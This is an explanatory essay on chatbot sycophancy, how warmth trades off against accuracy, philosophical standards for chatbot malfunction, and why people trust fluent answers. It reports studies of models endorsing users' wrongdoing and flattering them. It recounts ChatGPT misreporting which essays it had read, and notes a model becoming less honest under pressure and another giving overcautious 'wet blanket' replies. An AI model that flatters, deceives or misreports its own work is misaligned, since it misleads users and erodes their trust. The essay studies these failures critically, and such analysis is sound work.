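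Another explanation is that warm models avoid contradicting users, which fits the larger accuracy gaps when users were sad or wrong. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) cites a possible mechanism from earlier work, which found that a sycophantic model often still encodes the right answer but a preference for agreement suppresses it. However, the warm models also made more mistakes on plain trivia questions, where users had stated no view to contradict. Avoiding conflict therefore explains the extra errors in emotional conversations better than it explains the rest.

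The broadest explanation is that warmth and agreement occur together in human writing. A model that learns to sound like a trusted friend also learns friends' tendency to go along with a story. When someone asks whether Hitler escaped to Argentina, a warm model may reply, "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together," without saying that the story is false.

Researchers can look for such a connection inside a model. While it processes text, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers. By averaging these lists over warm examples and over cold ones and subtracting, researchers get a direction that corresponds to warmth. Adding some of it to the model's numbers as it writes makes the output warmer. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, did this for both warmth and sycophancy, mostly in Llama 2, a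 small model from 2023. They then gave the model pairs of answers and measured how often it favored the sycophantic or the warm one:

| Adjustment | Favored the sycophantic answer | Favored the warm answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 61.5% |
| More warmth | 84.5% | 66% |
| Less sycophancy | 46% | 26.5% |
| Less sycophancy and more warmth, directions separated | 51.5% | 43% |

Reducing sycophancy also removed more than half of the warmth, which suggests that the two depend on much of the same internal processing in this model. A mathematical correction that treats them as separate traits recovered part of the warmth. Adding warmth did not increase sycophancy, but sycophancy was already at 85% and had little room to rise. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports a related separation in a larger and newer model, where adjusting agreement with false claims barely changed agreement with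 true ones.

None of these experiments shows where the connection came from. Every model tested had already been through post-training, so raters who preferred pleasant answers could have created or strengthened it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) suggests that raters are not solely responsible. It compared the example replies that developers use early in post-training with the preference data they use later, and found the two about equally sycophantic per example.

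### When there is no right answer to check

Ibrahim and colleagues used questions with known answers, but many people who want a warm chatbot ask it questions without one, such as whether they treated a friend badly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others, and included GPT-4o.

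People endorsed the action in 39% of general requests for advice. The paper's summary says the models did so "49% more often than humans," which has caused the same confusion as the Oxford figure. Jason Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, a Korean article on the research, argues that the 49% must mean percentage points, since the most agreeable model endorsed 94% of actions and the press reported this as 55 points above the human rate. The labels in the paper's chart also give differences from 39%. The models' average was therefore about 87%, whereas a relative increase of 49% would give 58%.

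These rates exclude the majority of replies, which took no clear side. The typical model clearly approved or disapproved in 885 of 3,027 cases. A user asking for advice would therefore often get a noncommittal reply, but replies that did take a side nearly always favored the user.

The models approved of worse conduct less often, but still much too often. Cheng and colleagues selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all of them cases where the community had voted that they had. The models' replies sided with the writer in 51% of them. The replies also endorsed 47% of a collection of harmful or dishonest actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The Decoder describes a case in which someone had left trash hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their trash home. GPT-4o's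 reply called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and described the lack of bins as unfortunate.

Cheng and colleagues tested the effects of such replies in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. Some participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. Others discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. In each experiment, the replies either approved or disapproved of the participant's behavior.

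Participants rated the approving replies 9–15% higher in quality. They trusted the approving chatbot's competence and integrity more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were right, by about one point on a seven-point scale after the live chat. They were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship after the live chat, and 21–28% less willing in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received approval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism.

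The experiments had no neutral condition because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, so it is unclear how much approving replies discouraged apologies and how much critical ones encouraged them.

One of the experiments also varied the tone. Half the replies were warm and humanlike and half were neutral and machinelike, and each tone came with both approval and disapproval. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or whether they wanted to make amends. Their view of the quarrel did depend on whether the chatbot took their side, so making a sycophantic chatbot sound colder would not fix it.

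### Newer models

Most of the models in these studies are now old, and companies report that their successors are less sycophantic. OpenAI made this claim for GPT-5. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists sycophancy scores, where lower is better, of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the standard GPT-5 model and 4 for the version that reasons before answering.

Anthropic examined real conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Cuts Sycophancy 50% in New Relationship Guidance Models* reports that Anthropic thinks relationships are difficult because Claude is trained to be empathetic, is given only one side of the story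 and then gets pushback from the user. Anthropic then created training examples for this situation. Its next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance and also improved on other subjects.

These figures come from the companies' own tests and can't be compared with one another or with Cheng and colleagues' rates. A 9% rate over all requests for guidance could coexist with a much higher rate among users who are in the wrong. An outside experiment was also less favorable to ordinary chatbots. According to Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, Braden Hall and William Hart had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated them, one that challenged them, or a popular chatbot with its default settings. People reacted to the default chatbot much as they did to the validating one.

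Reducing sycophancy can also make a chatbot somewhat less warm. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, was markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor and hallucinated less. But it gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, the company's term for replies that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Newer models are not always more honest, either. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often made claims it knew to be false when instructed to and when it judged the harm to be low.

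### Can a chatbot be both?

A chatbot can be warm without saying anything false. "I'm sorry you're having such a hard week, and no, the Earth isn't flat" is warm and correct, and Cheng and colleagues' experiment depended on replies that were warm and still told people they were wrong. The trade-off between warmth and accuracy therefore comes from how a chatbot is made warmer, though common methods produce it easily. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm about feelings and direct about facts, it scored higher on TriviaQA than under any of their other instructions and lost only about a point in mathematics.

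Agreement differs from warmth because, when a user is wrong but wants to hear that she is right, a chatbot cannot agree with her and also answer accurately, however it is trained. A company that measures warmth by how much users like a reply will find it hard to distinguish warmth from agreement.

Methods meant to avoid the trade-off have had only partial success. Training Llama-8b with a tone suited to each subject raised its share of nonsycophantic answers on one demanding test only from about 4% to 10%. When Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a small model mainly for empathy, it became more empathetic but worse at recalling facts and less honest, though they tried this only once. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of honest disagreement from people who are good at it, such as skilled therapists.

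A large developer can afford to do this and to test the result. OpenAI made GPT-5.1 warmer and reported better scores in mathematics and programming, although nobody outside the company knows whether a less warm version would have scored higher. Ibrahim and colleagues expect that many makers of companion and counseling apps will keep using simple retraining like theirs. These makers might miss a problem if they rely on standard tests of knowledge and safety, since most of the warm models in the Oxford study did about as well on them as the originals.

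## By what standard does a chatbot count as working or broken?

The warm models in the Oxford study were trained to be warmer, and raters found that they were, but the models also gave more wrong answers. Whether that makes them broken depends on what a chatbot is for, and people who call one "working" or "broken" may be applying any of four standards.

### Four standards

By the *mechanical standard*, a chatbot works if it runs as its training made it run. ChatGPT failed this standard in February 2024, when a software bug made it write nonsense for several hours. An ordinary hallucination doesn't involve this kind of fault. In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) borrow two terms from software engineering. A program has a "bug" when it does not run as its programmers intended, while an "issue" is any problem that comes up in developing or using it. They classify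 ChatGPT's false statements as issues, because a system that learns general patterns from text is bound to get some facts wrong even when every part of it runs correctly.

A chatbot works by the *business standard* if it brings in the subscriptions, contracts or ad clicks its maker wants. It works by the *conversation standard* if it is a trustworthy conversation partner, which means roughly that its replies help the user with what she is trying to do and that its claims are at least as reliable as it makes them sound.

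By the *truth standard*, a chatbot works if its statements are true. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026), a paper on how chatbots should recover from errors, cites a similar definition, in which an error is any deviation from verified information, including omissions and fabrications. The paper itself focuses on errors of interaction and context, which a fact-checker could easily miss.

One answer can pass some of these standards and fail others. Suppose again that someone asks when Australia's parliament moved to Canberra, which happened in 1927:

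| Reply | Mechanical | Business | Conversation | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1927," which the model learned from many texts | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| "1931," a guess stated as fact, and the user never finds out | Pass | Probably pass | Fail | Fail |
| "1927," a lucky guess stated as fact | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| "1931," from a misprint in a good reference work, which the reply cites | Pass | Probably pass | Pass | Fail |
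| "I'm not sure," when the model lacks the fact | Pass | Doubtful | Pass | Nothing false |
| Gibberish from a faulty server | Fail | Fail | Fail | No statement to check |

When a chatbot guesses correctly, the user gains a true belief but no good reason to rely on the next answer. If it repeats a misprint from a source, it misleads her, even though a careful librarian would have done the same.

### The argument from function

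By the mechanical standard, a hallucination is normal operation. An argument about what chatbots are for leads to a harsher verdict:

1. An artifact's function is what people design it, sell it and keep it in use to do. If it works in a way that does this badly, it is malfunctioning.
2. People design chatbots, sell them and keep them in use to converse.
3. Good conversation requires speakers to say only what they have adequate evidence for.
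4. Therefore, a chatbot that fluently states a falsehood it has no evidence for is malfunctioning.

The opening premise combines two theories of function. On the designer-intention theory, an artifact's function is whatever its designer meant it to do. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, explain why this theory is incomplete, using the example of an AI system for diagnosing cancer with a design flaw that leaves it unable to recognize the simplest tumors. The system works exactly as designed, yet doctors would still say it is supposed to recognize those tumors.

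On the selected-effect theory, a thing's function is the effect that explains why things of its kind still exist. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping kept our ancestors alive, so pumping is the function. People keep making knives because knives cut, so a knife that doesn't cut is a bad knife, whatever its designer intended. Simion and Kelp accept both selected-effect functions and functions that come from a designer's intentions, and hold that the selected effect generally takes priority when the two conflict.

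They also judge malfunction by how a thing works rather than by a single result. A heart malfunctions when the way it works would not pump blood reliably enough under normal conditions. By this test, the chatbot that repeated a misprint gave a false answer without malfunctioning. But a chatbot that states a birthday with the same confidence whether or not it ever learned the date has an unreliable way of answering questions about birthdays. OpenAI's o4-mini, which answered nearly every SimpleQA question and was usually wrong, was malfunctioning on questions like those, even if it worked properly for drafting an email.

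Some philosophers would dispute the second premise, though it may seem obvious from the way companies advertise chatbots. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini, in *Social Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models*, say that these systems are designed to predict the next token. They treat playing a part in a conversation as a further use that the technology allows, much as someone can use a chair to block a door. If so, the designer-intention theory gives no reason to call a confident "1931" a malfunction. But this describes the language model better than the product. A company that adds preference training, a system prompt and a chat window has designed something for conversation. Pantsar and Fabry count factual accuracy among the aims of that training, along with coherent language and avoiding harm.

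The third premise comes from the British philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that people in conversation follow a Cooperative Principle, each contributing what the accepted purpose of the exchange calls for at that point. Under more specific maxims, speakers should give enough information, be relevant and be clear. Under the maxim of Quality, they should try to say what is true and avoid saying what they believe is false or lack adequate evidence for. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, shortens this maxim to "Speak knowledgeably!"

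Listeners depend on these maxims to infer more than a speaker states. In one of Grice's examples, a driver is out of gas, and a passerby says there is a garage around the corner. The driver infers that the garage is probably open, because otherwise the remark would be pointless. Similarly, someone who reads that parliament moved in 1931 infers that the date has some basis.

It is less clear what counts as evidence for a chatbot. A web page it has just retrieved surely counts. Training arguably counts too, if the fact occurred often enough for the model to get it right reliably. The model's internal probabilities can also carry information about whether it is likely to be right. A statement would then be unsupported if the reply presented it as settled when the model was likely to get it wrong.

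On this reading, whether a statement has support matters more than whether it is true. A correct guess stated as fact breaks Grice's maxim as badly as a wrong one, because the chatbot arrived at both by guessing.

### When seeming trustworthy is enough

The argument has a problem if a product's function includes whatever keeps it in use. People cannot check most factual answers, so they may come back because the answers *seem* trustworthy. On the selected-effect theory, seeming trustworthy would then be the function, and the confident "1931" would perform it perfectly. Similarly, a hoverfly's stripes have the function of making it look like a wasp, and nobody thinks the fly is defective because it cannot sting.

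Companies do select chatbots in roughly this way. OpenAI released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o partly because users in the A/B test seemed to like it. If a company keeps choosing versions this way, users' approval becomes a large part of why the current version exists.

Users probably want true replies, and they may come back only because they believe they are getting them. But the selected-effect theory defines a chatbot's function by what actually kept the product going, and errors that nobody discovered did not drive users away.

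The appearance of trustworthiness needs some real accuracy to support it. Birds avoid hoverflies because they look like wasps the birds have met, and people trust confident answers partly because many of the ones they checked were right. How much accuracy this takes depends on how often people check. Programmers run the code a model writes, so it stays in use among them by being right. For people who ask about the Hanseatic League, sounding right may be enough. The same chatbot could therefore have different functions in different uses, and the argument works best where users' checks have shaped the product.

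A critic of Simion and Kelp raises the related problem that an AI system can perform its function reliably and still not deserve trust, because the function may work against the person who relies on it. The critic suggests judging a system by the norms of the social role it fills. A pharmacist who advises a customer should know what she is talking about, even if the shop's owner hired her for her sales figures. If a chatbot takes over part of that role, the same norm applies. Social roles are a firmer basis for the conversation standard than function, because a company cannot change what counts as a failure by changing what it selects for.

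### Can a chatbot get something wrong if it doesn't care about truth?

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT's output is *bullshit* in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to the truth. If ChatGPT has no intentions, they reason, it does not intend to convey truths, and if it does have intentions, its design suggests that it intends to produce convincing text. They call this "soft" bullshit, which requires no intention to mislead anyone about the speaker's aims. More tentatively, they suggest that it may be "hard" bullshit, which does require that intention, because ChatGPT's makers designed it to seem like a speaker with beliefs and intentions of its own.

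On this view, a false answer is not a breakdown, because the chatbot produces true answers by the same process. The three philosophers therefore object to the word "hallucination," which implies a departure from that process.

True and false answers do come from the same process, but calling a chatbot "indifferent" to the truth can mean either that it does not care about the truth or that its answers do not depend on it. A thermometer does not care about the temperature, but its reading depends on the temperature, so one that shows 30°C in the snow is broken. To decide whether a chatbot can malfunction in this way, one has to know how much its answers depend on the facts. Training that rewards correct answers strengthens that dependence. The newer OpenAI model that often declined to answer on SimpleQA was less indifferent in the second sense, whether or not it cared, so the charge of bullshit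 fits it less well than it fits a model straight out of pretraining.

A chatbot's text could also be bullshit without the chatbot itself bullshitting. Sarah Fisher, a philosopher at Cardiff University, distinguishes the act of bullshitting from bullshit itself, and leaves open whether one always involves the other.

Pantsar and Fabry reject "bullshitting" as a metaphor for chatbots' mistakes, along with "hallucinating" and "confabulating." In their account, a metaphor can fail because the two things it compares are too dissimilar, because their parts cannot be workably matched, or because it relies on something obscure. "Life is hell" fails in the last way, since most people understand life better than hell. They argue that none of the three metaphors helps people understand chatbots' mistakes, and that users who have to catch those mistakes need a description that does not confuse them.

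They object mainly to what the failure is called, but they still call it a "mistake," which implies a standard. They also describe ChatGPT as designed to work most of the time. But a light bulb that does not light is defective, even though its manufacturer expects a few in every batch to fail.

Almotahari objects more radically that chatbots neither cooperate nor assert anything. A cooperative speaker has what Almotahari calls discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. This respect must be mutual, because someone who receives consideration and gives none back is mooching. But nobody owes a language model such respect, so the model cannot be showing it to us and is not a cooperative speaker. Because assertion, in its central cases, passes on knowledge through cooperation, a chatbot's sentences are not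 assertions.

Even if we owe a chatbot nothing, it may not follow that the chatbot shows no respect. Perhaps we owe it nothing because we can't harm it, however considerately it behaves. Other philosophers also think that what matters is how the listener learns something. Almotahari quotes Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller, who ask why an airport announcement should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does.

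Almotahari suggests that chatbots may pass on knowledge the way reliable clocks do. Even if Almotahari is right, chatbots would still be open to criticism, because a clock that runs an hour slow is a bad clock even though it asserts nothing. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, thinks users engage in make-believe, reading the text as if someone meant it. That may describe what users are doing, but it does not settle whether they should believe what they read.

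Stone and Stojnić defend the truth standard without assuming that chatbots have minds. They argue that words keep their ordinary meanings whatever the speaker intends. Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by a slip of the tongue. She has said something false and loses the point. In the same way, "Parliament moved in 1931" is a false English sentence whether or not anyone meant it. Stone and Stojnić compare chatbots with chess programs, whose output people rightly interpret as chess moves even though the programs do not intend to follow the rules. One could add that such a program can also make an illegal move.

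### Deserving trust

In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues distinguish trust, an attitude of the user, from trustworthiness, a property of the chatbot. A trustworthy chatbot is competent at its tasks and signals what people can and cannot rely on it for, so that they can match their trust to its competence. It therefore needs to be well calibrated as well as accurate.

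In early 2023, ChatGPT told one of these researchers that Leonardo da Vinci had painted the Mona Lisa in 1815, almost three centuries after his death. Anyone who knows roughly when Leonardo lived would catch this, but an invented reference is harder to catch. When the same researcher asked for a short essay on a philosophical theory of the mind, Google's Bard cited a book by "J. Sutton" and "P. Levy." No such book exists, but John Sutton and Neil Levy are real scholars who have written on the subject, so a student would see nothing wrong with the reference, though a specialist would.

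People often rely on experts whose reasoning they cannot follow, judging them by their track record, their biases and what other experts think of them. Heersmink and colleagues argue that these methods work poorly for chatbots. Developers disclose little about the training text, so users cannot tell which subjects it covers well. Even specialists have trouble explaining why a model gave a particular answer.

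Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, reaches a similar conclusion about one way people decide whether to believe something they read online, which is to test the source on a subject they already know. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, an obscure idea in the philosophy of science, it replied that it had no information. But when Magnus first asked about a better-known related topic, ChatGPT could answer well and then produce several paragraphs about the obscure thesis, often with serious mistakes. In one exchange it said the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, though neither Popper nor Lewis is in the name. A reader who had tested ChatGPT on the better-known topic would have trusted its unreliable answers about the obscure one.

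These examples come from 2023, and a current chatbot with web search would probably do better on all of them. Magnus also argues that a chatbot could never be an authority, because it has a model of what people say but no model of the world. That claim looks much weaker now that language models prove hard theorems and write working software. But a user still cannot assume that a chatbot that proves a theorem correctly will also be right about her lease.

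### The editor that had not read the essays

Nothing suggests that the model was running abnormally when Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT in 2025 to help her choose essays for a literary agent. Failing to open a link is a routine problem. If ChatGPT had admitted that failure, the reply would not have helped her choose, but it would have been honest.

The conversation went wrong before she sent the first link. She asked ChatGPT how it would know which pieces were strongest, and it replied that it would know "by reading them, the same way an editor or agent would." That answer gave her reason to treat its later praise as a judgment based on reading the pieces.

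ChatGPT clearly failed the truth standard when it invented a quotation about Instagram, and again when it misreported which essays it had been able to open. That standard is less useful for judging ChatGPT's praise. Fact-checkers set aside matters of opinion, and "stunning" is an opinion, so the most sycophantic replies would escape a fact-check, as Stone and Stojnić point out. But these replies fail Grice's standard, because ChatGPT had no basis for an opinion about essays it had not seen.

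Stone and Stojnić then imagine a more advanced chatbot that could read like an editor and really did find the essays stunning. They think its extravagant flattery would still be wrong, because it would lead people to overestimate the tool and use it compulsively. They have the same worry about ChatGPT's unrequested offer to write a paragraph for her letter to the agent. The offer contained no falsehood, but it encouraged her to keep going.

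This seems too strict as a rule about praise, since a human editor who admires an essay may say so, and the writer may benefit. Praise should be judged by whether it helps with the task. Guinzburg wanted to know which essays to send, and ChatGPT called her selection "a fantastic spread." Grice's maxims about information and relevance partly explain why this would be a poor answer even if the praise were sincere, since it does not help her choose. The maxims do not cover how months of flattery affect a person's habits, which no single reply would reveal.

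Even by the business standard, the result was mixed. ChatGPT kept Guinzburg typing for a long time, but she then published the screenshots and compared the experience to an episode of *Black Mirror*, a television series about technology going wrong.

### The airline's refund policy

Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement fare after traveling, and gave him a link to a page with the correct policy. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words," but the airline argued that Moffatt could have followed the link.

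The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which decides small claims, ruled for the customer in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). It saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the airline's website was accurate and another was not. The tribunal also considered it irrelevant whether the information came from an ordinary page or a chatbot.

The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. This requires a false statement, but the company must also have failed to take reasonable care that its information was accurate, and the customer must have reasonably relied on it. This test is close to the conversation standard, but it places the duty on the company, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether a chatbot can assert anything or care about the truth.

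The tribunal did not find out how the chatbot worked, because Air Canada provided no information about that. Moffatt used the chatbot a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, so it may have given a scripted reply, in which case it probably ran exactly as programmed. The decision fits Stone and Stojnić's view that people should judge a system's statements the same way whatever mechanism produces them.

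Air Canada's accountants might judge the chatbot differently. A chatbot that saves the airline enough in staff costs can remain profitable even if a wrong answer occasionally costs several hundred dollars. The tribunal's decisions also do not bind other courts.

### A companion for someone who wants comfort

Suppose a man who lives alone tells a companion app he has had an awful day, and it replies, "I've been worried about you since this morning." The reply is false, because the software did nothing between his messages. The app has therefore failed by the truth standard and by a strict reading of the argument from function, but that verdict seems absurd if he knows it is a program and finds the line soothing.

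Grice's account can avoid this result, because what counts as a good contribution depends on the accepted purpose of the exchange. An actor who says he is the Prince of Denmark is not misinforming the audience. Mallory's idea of make-believe also fits this case better than a question about Canberra, because the user has chosen to talk to an invented character. Ferrario and colleagues note that people expect accuracy from some chatbot conversations and look for support or comfort in others. For this man, the app might work well when it consoles him and badly when it forgets his dog's name.

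But if he then asks whether it is safe to take a second sleeping pill, he needs a fact, and the requirement of adequate evidence applies again, even though the character and tone have not changed. The reply "Of course, you deserve a good night's sleep" would suit the character but could seriously harm him.

He may not notice that he has stepped outside the make-believe. Some researchers recommend thinking of chatbots as playing roles, so that people are less likely to mistake them for persons, but Ferrario and colleagues argue that a convincing role has the opposite effect. Users begin by talking as if the system understood them, then act as if it did, and may end by crediting it with real expertise or feelings. The argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how many users go this far. If the man does, he may take the answer about the pill as advice from a friend who has worried about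 him all day and would surely have checked.

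## Why do people take a fluent answer to be an accurate one?

The man who asked his companion app about a second sleeping pill cannot test the answer before he acts on it. He can judge it only by signs such as how easy it is to read, how confident it sounds, and whether it seems to come from someone who wishes him well. People judge one another's claims by the same signs, often with good results. Psychologists studied these signs long before chatbots existed, and recent experiments show how far people also rely on them when judging chatbots.

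### Ease of reading

*Processing fluency* is the feeling that something is easy to take in, and fluent text usually produces it in the reader. In the classic experiment, Reber and Schwarz (1999, *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the kind "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which are easy to read on white, and the rest were in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. The students more often judged a statement true when its color was easy to read.

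*Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* reports two online studies in which people read high-contrast statements faster but did not believe them more. Pooling these results with earlier ones suggested that the color effect is less robust than researchers had thought.

The evidence that repetition makes statements seem true is much stronger. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) reviews experiments in which people rated statements as more probably true if they had heard them before. In one, experimenters told participants that everything a particular voice said was false, yet participants later believed those statements more than new ones. People also found the rhyming "Birds of a feather flock together" more convincing than a version ending in "conjointly". The repetition effect is reliable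 for groups but hard to measure in individuals. In *Assessing the truth effect's reliability and test–retest stability* (Calio, Nadarevic and Musch, 2025), the same people took the test twice, about a week apart, and their scores in one session barely predicted their scores in the other.

Reber and Unkelbach also mention that a word is easier to process when the start of the sentence leads the reader to expect it. A language model writes by choosing probable next words, so its text should be easy to process for this reason. This is an inference, because these experiments did not use chatbot text.

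It isn't foolish to use ease as a clue. A claim often feels easy because the reader has met it before, and if most of what she has met is true, most claims that feel easy will be true as well. Reber and Unkelbach make this argument with Bayes' theorem, which also shows when the clue fails. Suppose 70% of the answers on a hobbyists' forum are right. The people who know the subject also explain it better, so 80% of the right answers are well written, compared with 40% of the wrong ones. Then

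odds that a well-written answer is right = odds that any answer is right × P(well written | right) / P(well written | wrong)

Suppose 70% of the answers on a forum are right, and right answers are twice as likely as wrong ones to be well written. Good writing then raises the odds that an answer is right from 7:3 to 14:3, so a well-written answer is right 82% of the time. Now suppose a chatbot is also right 70% of the time but writes every answer well. Readers can't use the quality of its writing to tell right answers from wrong ones. A reader who judges the chatbot's answers as she would the forum's will expect 82% of them to be right, but only 70% will be.

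People can unlearn the habit if they get feedback. In another experiment that Reber and Unkelbach describe, participants first saw statements they could easily judge, such as "A day has 24 hours." For one group, all the legible statements were false and all the faint ones true. When these participants later judged obscure claims, they trusted the harder-to-read ones more. But they had learned from statements they already knew to be true or false, and chatbot users seldom get such clear feedback.

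### Confident advisers

People also tend to believe advisers who sound sure of themselves, which psychologists call the *confidence heuristic*. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers who had estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident one. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), people also overestimated how much the more confident adviser knew and how often that adviser's judgments were correct.

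A person's confidence is often a fair guide to their accuracy, because people who know a subject have more reason to be sure and those who bluff risk their reputation. Some people also interpret confidence carefully. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones. Advisers could also seem more expert by varying their confidence between predictions. A chatbot that sounds equally confident about everything gives even a reflective reader no such variation to judge by.

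### What an explanation conveys

A model's internal probabilities contain some information about whether its answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this information reaches the reader. Each of their 301 American participants saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Some participants got multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others got trivia questions, answered by a small version of GPT-4o.

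To measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, one can pick a right answer and a wrong one at random and ask how often the right one received the higher confidence. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. For ordinary explanations, the scores were:

| Model and questions | Model's internal confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
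| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (small version), trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers also expected the multiple-choice answers to be right much more often than they were. The study's design exaggerates this overconfidence. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models' confidence was low, and the models got only about half of the multiple-choice questions right, so readers used to more accurate answers had reason to expect more. This choice of questions does less to explain why readers could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones.

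In a second experiment, the models wrote explanations of three lengths and with three degrees of confidence. For GPT-3.5, a long explanation typically had 115 words and a short one 34, while the briefest version gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Participants sensibly lowered their estimates when they read "I am not sure." But they also raised their estimates when the explanation was longer, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 on that measure with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest version.

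A long answer may seem accurate partly because it is tiring to check. In Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues' *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating several chatbots often confused correctness with other qualities, such as relevance and consistency. As the tasks got denser, they relied more on surface features and let well-written mistakes pass.

People's stated trust in an answer is a separate matter from whether they act on it and whether they end up right. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves after seeing the model's answer, and they chose the same option 82% of the time. That included a good deal of *overreliance*, or accepting a chatbot's output when it is wrong. Yet following the model was mostly reasonable. When participants overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39%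 of those questions. Their confidence was too high, but they knew so little about the subjects that they had no better way to choose.

In the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers' confidence estimates were much closer to the truth, but their own answers were no more accurate.

### Citations

A citation seems to offer more than a confident tone, because the reader can follow it. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 303 people each typed ten questions of their own into a website and rated how much they trusted the answers from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote every answer. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. For some of those who saw citations, the software replaced the relevant links with links from other people's questions.

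Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one citation and five was not statistically significant. The software attached the links after GPT-4 had written the text, so the links could not have made the answers more accurate.

The evidence is weak for the experiment's best-known claim, that even random citations raised trust. In Ding and colleagues' statistical model, a citation added 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, but being irrelevant took away 0.27 of that. They do not test whether the remaining advantage of about 0.13 points differs from zero. The model also treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

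Participants rarely checked the citations, even by a lenient measure. The researchers counted an answer as checked if a participant held the mouse over a bracketed number, which showed the link's address, and participants did this for fewer than 10% of the answers that had citations. When they did check a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than one without any citation. But their trust in the next few answers did not fall significantly, even though the system had just given them an irrelevant source. Perhaps they took it for an isolated mistake, or could not tell from the web address alone that the source was irrelevant.

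### Manners and machines

Some of the trust people place in a chatbot may come from treating it as a person. Clifford Nass, Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber's *Computers are social actors* (1994) describes five experiments on this tendency. In one, people used a tutoring program and then rated its performance. They gave kinder ratings when they answered on the same computer than on a different one, much as people soften their criticism of someone who asks them for it directly. They did not believe the computer was human, and the experiments also provided evidence against the explanation that they were thinking of its programmers.

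Social rules work well between people because someone who listens closely and answers kindly may really want to help, and will have to face the other person again if the advice turns out badly. A chatbot's courtesy takes no extra effort and is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, suggest thinking of a chatbot as a highly skilled salesperson whose goals come from the company that deploys it. They argue that fluent, attentive conversation sets off a *halo effect*, in which people who see one good quality assume others, such as competence.

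This essay presents no new data, and its comparison is too harsh for a chatbot whose maker rewards it for correct answers. Being polite to a computer is also different from believing what it says, so the older experiments don't show that good manners make people accept false statements.

### A warm chatbot with a search button

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested this more directly. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. Each person got three right answers and three wrong ones from the chatbot. One question asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer is the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot's wrong answer was a mosquito.

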